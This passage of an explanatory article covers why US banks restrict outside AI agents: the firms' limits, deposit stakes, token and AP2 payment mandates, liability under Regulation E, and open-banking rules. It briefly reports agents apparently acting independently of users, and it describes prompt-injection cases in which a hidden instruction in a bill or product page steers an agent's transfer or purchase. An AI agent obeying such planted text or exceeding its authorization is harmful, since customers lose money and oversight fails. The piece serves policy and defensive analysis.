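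JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the bank's position during an earnings call on October 13, saying, "You don't want rogue agents." Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab described their own limits the next day, and Citi issued a statement the same week.

### What each firm blocks

Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, covers two of the banks. Schwab's plans come from a Chinese financial news site, in 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), and Morgan Stanley's from unnamed people who spoke to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Together with Hong's account of JPMorgan, they give this picture:

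| Firm | What it blocks | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Outside agents that use a customer's login | Data sharing that the customer has authorized, through open-banking providers |
| Citi | Outside agents that log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Limited read-only access through certain open-banking providers |
| Bank of America | Not set out in detail, but it is limiting agents' access to deposits | Reading balances through authorized connections |
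| Charles Schwab | Unauthorized agents that log in for a client | A planned MCP connection for balances and research, without transfers |
| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents on its platforms | Not reported |

Wells Fargo also appears in some reports as a bank that limits agents, but they don't say what it blocks.

Open banking lets customers share their account data with other companies through a channel the bank controls. Most of these banks let an outside agent see a customer's balance through an approved channel, but don't let it move money.

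It is hard to tell how much had already gone wrong. Mills reports that major banks had detected unauthorized agents inside customer accounts, that some agents seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted call centers. But the sources are mostly unnamed, Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, and Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

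In the typical case that Mills describes, the customer gave an agent their login, which most banks' rules forbid. Many banks can't tell whether such an agent is following the customer's instructions, because an agent paying a bill as asked and one acting on a prompt injection both log in with the right password and request a transfer.

### Safety, deposits and the banks' own agents

The banks say they are protecting customers. They also have a great deal of money at stake. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while some online accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. In a year, $10,000 of idle cash would earn $10 in the average checking account and at least $330 in one of those online accounts. Many people never move the money, but an agent could do it for them every week.

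Albu cites figures from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charles Scharf, dismissed this fear as exaggerated. He said that accounts with higher rates have existed for years and that customers can already switch quickly online. They can, but those who haven't may find switching tedious, and an agent could do it for them.

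The banks are also building their own products. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) mentions Smart Cash, JPMorgan's service for sweeping idle cash, and Schwab's assistant, Charley. In June, EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI ambitions hinge on a familiar banking asset* described JPMorgan's plans for customer-facing agents, which could include help with travel planning. A ban on outside agents gives these products a head start.

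JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid ended with Plaid agreeing to pay for data access. The bank had found that only 13% of the data requests reaching its systems came from customers making transactions. Disputes over agents could end similarly, with a bank first refusing access on security grounds and later signing a commercial contract.

Still, the deposit explanation doesn't fit everything the banks did. An agent needs only read access to notice $10,000 earning nothing and tell the customer where to move it, so banks that cared only about deposits would have good reason to block read access too. The security problem would also exist even if every account paid 5%. Most likely, the banks were motivated by both deposits and security. The two motives will be easier to tell apart once outside agents can prove who they are and what the customer permitted. A bank that still refuses them while letting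 its own agent make the same transfers will find it harder to justify the refusal on safety grounds.

### A password, a read-only token or a signed mandate

A password can't limit what an agent does, so an agent that has one can read statements, pay a stranger and change the customer's mailing address. The bank can check that the password is correct but not who typed it, and a one-time code helps little if the customer shares that too. JPMorgan's statement covers agents that the bank detects, so an agent that imitates a person well enough may still get through.

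Read-only tokens let customers give an app access to their bank data without sharing their password. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a nonprofit industry body, publishes a common standard for these tokens in North America. The customer logs in on the bank's page and chooses what to share, and the bank issues a token to the app. The consent can specify which accounts and kinds of data the app may read, how far back the data goes, and how long the access lasts. The bank checks the token at each request, so it can cut off one app without affecting the others.

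Even with "read-only" access, a dishonest recipient who receives the account and routing numbers can try to pull money out through the ACH network, which carries direct debits between US banks. A bank can reduce this risk by sharing a substitute account number that it can cancel separately.

A payment mandate is a signed statement of what a user has authorized an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, first appeared in September 2025 with three kinds:

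- An Intent Mandate describes what the user wants.
- A Cart Mandate lists the exact goods and price. The merchant signs it to commit to the sale, and the user then approves it.
- A Payment Mandate tells the card network and the card's issuer that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

That first version concentrated on card payments. A mandate could let Muse buy a printer but wouldn't let it log in to a bank and move savings.

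| | Customer's password | Read-only token | AP2 mandate, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits it can express | None | Accounts, kinds of data, period | Merchants, products, refunds, expiry |
| Duties it carries | None | None in the token, though a contract or law may require deletion | None after the purchase, though it can require the user to approve the cart first |
| How to revoke it | Change the password and end open sessions | Cancel that token | Wait for it to expire, or block the card |
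| Who can verify it | The bank, which can't tell who is using it | The bank that issued it | Anyone in the payment who trusts the user's signing key |

None of the three carries the kind of obligation that XACML can attach to a permission, so a customer who cancels a token still depends on the app company to delete the data it already has.

Identifying the agent is a separate problem. Andrew Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), he defends the banks' limits because agents lack verifiable credentials that identify them and their mandates. He wants an agent to be able to show that a verified person authorized it to do particular things. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer-service company, are working on part of this problem. Their Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed "Poppy", covers how an agent identifies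 itself to a company and gets the customer's permission.

A bank can ask for a customer's approval more easily than a shop can, because it already knows the customer. It doesn't need a national identity system to text the customer, "Muse wants to pay $80 to City Electric. Approve?" The bank would then have an approval for one payee and one amount, given outside the agent's control. Scalable Capital in Germany does roughly this. Since August 2026, its customers have been able to place trades through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but they must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

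Approving each payment wouldn't suit customers who want an agent to work while they sleep. Banks could offer them a separate agent login with its own spending limit and a fixed list of payees. Many business accounts already let the owner create similar logins for employees.

### One Intent Mandate, field by field

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent, "Find me a color laser printer under $300 that works with my laptop." The customer is about to board a flight, so the agent has to choose and buy the printer alone. In the code that Google released with the first version of AP2, the Intent Mandate has six fields:

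| Field | Value in this example | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| `user_cart_confirmation_required` | False | Whether the agent may buy without showing the customer the cart |
| `natural_language_description` | "Color laser printer under $300, compatible with my laptop" | Nothing exactly, because it is ordinary prose |
| `merchants` | Two named shops | Whether the seller is one of them |
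| `skus` | Empty | Nothing, because an empty list allows any product |
| `requires_refundability` | True | Whether the seller offers refunds on the item |
| `intent_expiry` | Midnight on Friday | Whether the mandate has expired |

The agent writes the description and the customer confirms it. The first field can be false only if the customer has signed the mandate, so an agent can't give itself permission to skip the confirmation.

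There is no field for a maximum price. The $300 limit appears only in the description, where a language model has to interpret it. This is a soft mechanism in Baracaldo's sense, even though the mandate around it has a cryptographic signature. If the agent buys a $900 printer from an approved shop, all the exact checks pass. (Google's code describes these as initial fields and says that purchases made without the user present will need more.)

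The fields don't limit the number of purchases either, so an agent that retries a lost order at the other shop could buy two printers. The customer can fix both problems with a single-use card number that the issuer caps at $300. The issuer then refuses any charge above $300 and any second order, however the agent interprets the description.

Even with a price cap, nobody has verified that the agent chose well. The customer's signature proves that they agreed to a sentence, but not that the printer works with the laptop or that the agent compared it with better ones. A seller could hide text in a product page telling agents to rank its printer first, and the resulting order would satisfy every field. A merchant's signature on the cart proves only what the merchant agreed to sell.

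The customer could fill in the `skus` field with one exact product, which would make the agent's choice easy to check, but then the customer would have done the shopping. When the customer is present, the Cart Mandate is a better solution, because the agent searches and the customer sees the exact printer and price before paying. When the customer is away, the refund requirement may be the most useful field in the mandate, because the agent will sometimes choose badly and a refundable purchase is easier to undo.

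### Who pays for a wrong transfer

Bank of America is working with agent developers on rules for who bears the loss when an agent's payment goes wrong. The default rules for consumers come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. A customer who promptly reports a stolen card or password usually loses no more than $50. The limit rises to $500 after two business days, and a customer who fails to report a fraudulent transfer on a statement for more than 60 days can lose whatever the thief takes after that.

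This protection has an exception that matters greatly for agents. If the customer gave someone the means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, for example, the customer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the customer permitted. Dimon similarly warned that customers who let an outside agent into their accounts are responsible for that decision.

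Suppose a customer gives an agent their password to pay an $80 electricity bill, and $2,000 leaves the account:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief stole the password from the agent's maker and made the transfer | The bank, apart from the customer's limited share |
| The agent misread the bill and paid the wrong account | The customer |
| The agent did so after the customer had told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | The bank |
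| A fraudster hid an instruction in the bill, and the agent followed it | Unclear |

The last case is difficult. The customer never gave the fraudster access, which suggests that the bank should pay, but the agent made the transfer with a login the customer had supplied, which suggests that the bank should not.

The law refers to a "person" who receives the means of access and defines a person as a human being or an organization, so an AI agent is not a person under the law. A court would probably treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received access. If the customer runs an open-source agent on their own laptop, there may be no such company, and the transfer looks very much like the customer's own.

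Changing the password doesn't necessarily end the customer's liability, because the exception depends on notifying the bank. Customers can now easily revoke an agent's access without notifying the bank, or the reverse, so a bank that accepts agents should provide a button that revokes access and records the notice.

A separate law covers credit cards and generally caps a consumer's liability for unauthorized use at $50. Regulation E doesn't protect company accounts. A company generally bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer if its bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The company using the payments agent therefore can't count on a refund, which makes its internal approvals more important.

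These rules mostly divide losses between customers and banks, and contain little about what the agent's maker owes either of them. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI labs shouldn't get immunity from liability, and that holding developers responsible for their products is the best way to ensure safety. According to Albu, regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but thought the law might need to clarify how a customer authorizes an autonomous system and who is liable when it makes a mistake.

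### The open-banking rule

Congress gave consumers a right to their financial data in section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement it. The rule would require banks to share a customer's data free of charge, through a proper interface, with companies the customer authorized.

The rule also imposed duties that a token doesn't carry. A company could collect, use and keep only the data reasonably necessary for the service the customer had asked for. An agent that used a customer's transactions to plan a budget, for example, couldn't also use them to target advertising. The company's authorization would last at most a year unless the customer renewed it. Once it expired, the company would have to stop collecting data and could generally no longer keep what it had.

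Banks challenged the rule in court, and the bureau decided to rewrite it. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule during the rewrite. Without an enforceable rule, access depends largely on private contracts, such as JPMorgan's paid agreement with Plaid.

The rewrite could affect AI agents directly. The statute defines a consumer to include an agent or representative acting for an individual, and in August 2025 the bureau asked for comments on who should qualify as a representative. Congress wrote that definition with human agents in mind, so it isn't clear that it covers Muse or the company behind it.

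Even the 2024 rule wouldn't have forced JPMorgan to let Muse pay bills. It required banks to share the information needed to start a payment, including an account number, but didn't require them to carry out transfers on an outside company's instructions.

### Guidance for banks' own agents

US bank regulators have also left a gap in their guidance on the agents that banks build for themselves. In April 2026, they issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model, such as one that underestimates how many borrowers will default. The guidance covers how banks should test and monitor their models, but it excludes agentic AI.

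Banks can still apply the same ideas voluntarily. In Daly's article, Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for auditors and security specialists, argues that auditors need to test the whole sequence of an agent's work as well as each step, including paths nobody expected. He wants companies to reassess their controls when they update a model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or broaden an agent's mandate. Schwab could do this for Charley because it controls when Charley changes, but to do it for Muse, it would need Meta to agree to announce every update.

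Singapore has addressed agents more directly. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly include AI agents. Financial institutions would be expected to keep an inventory of the AI they use and to judge each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Riskier uses would need stronger controls, including human oversight, testing and monitoring after launch.

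Under that approach, an agent that reads balances would need lighter controls than one that sends payments. But the Singapore proposal, like SR 26-2, covers AI that a financial institution uses itself, so it would apply to a bank's own payment assistant but not to an agent that a customer brings from outside.
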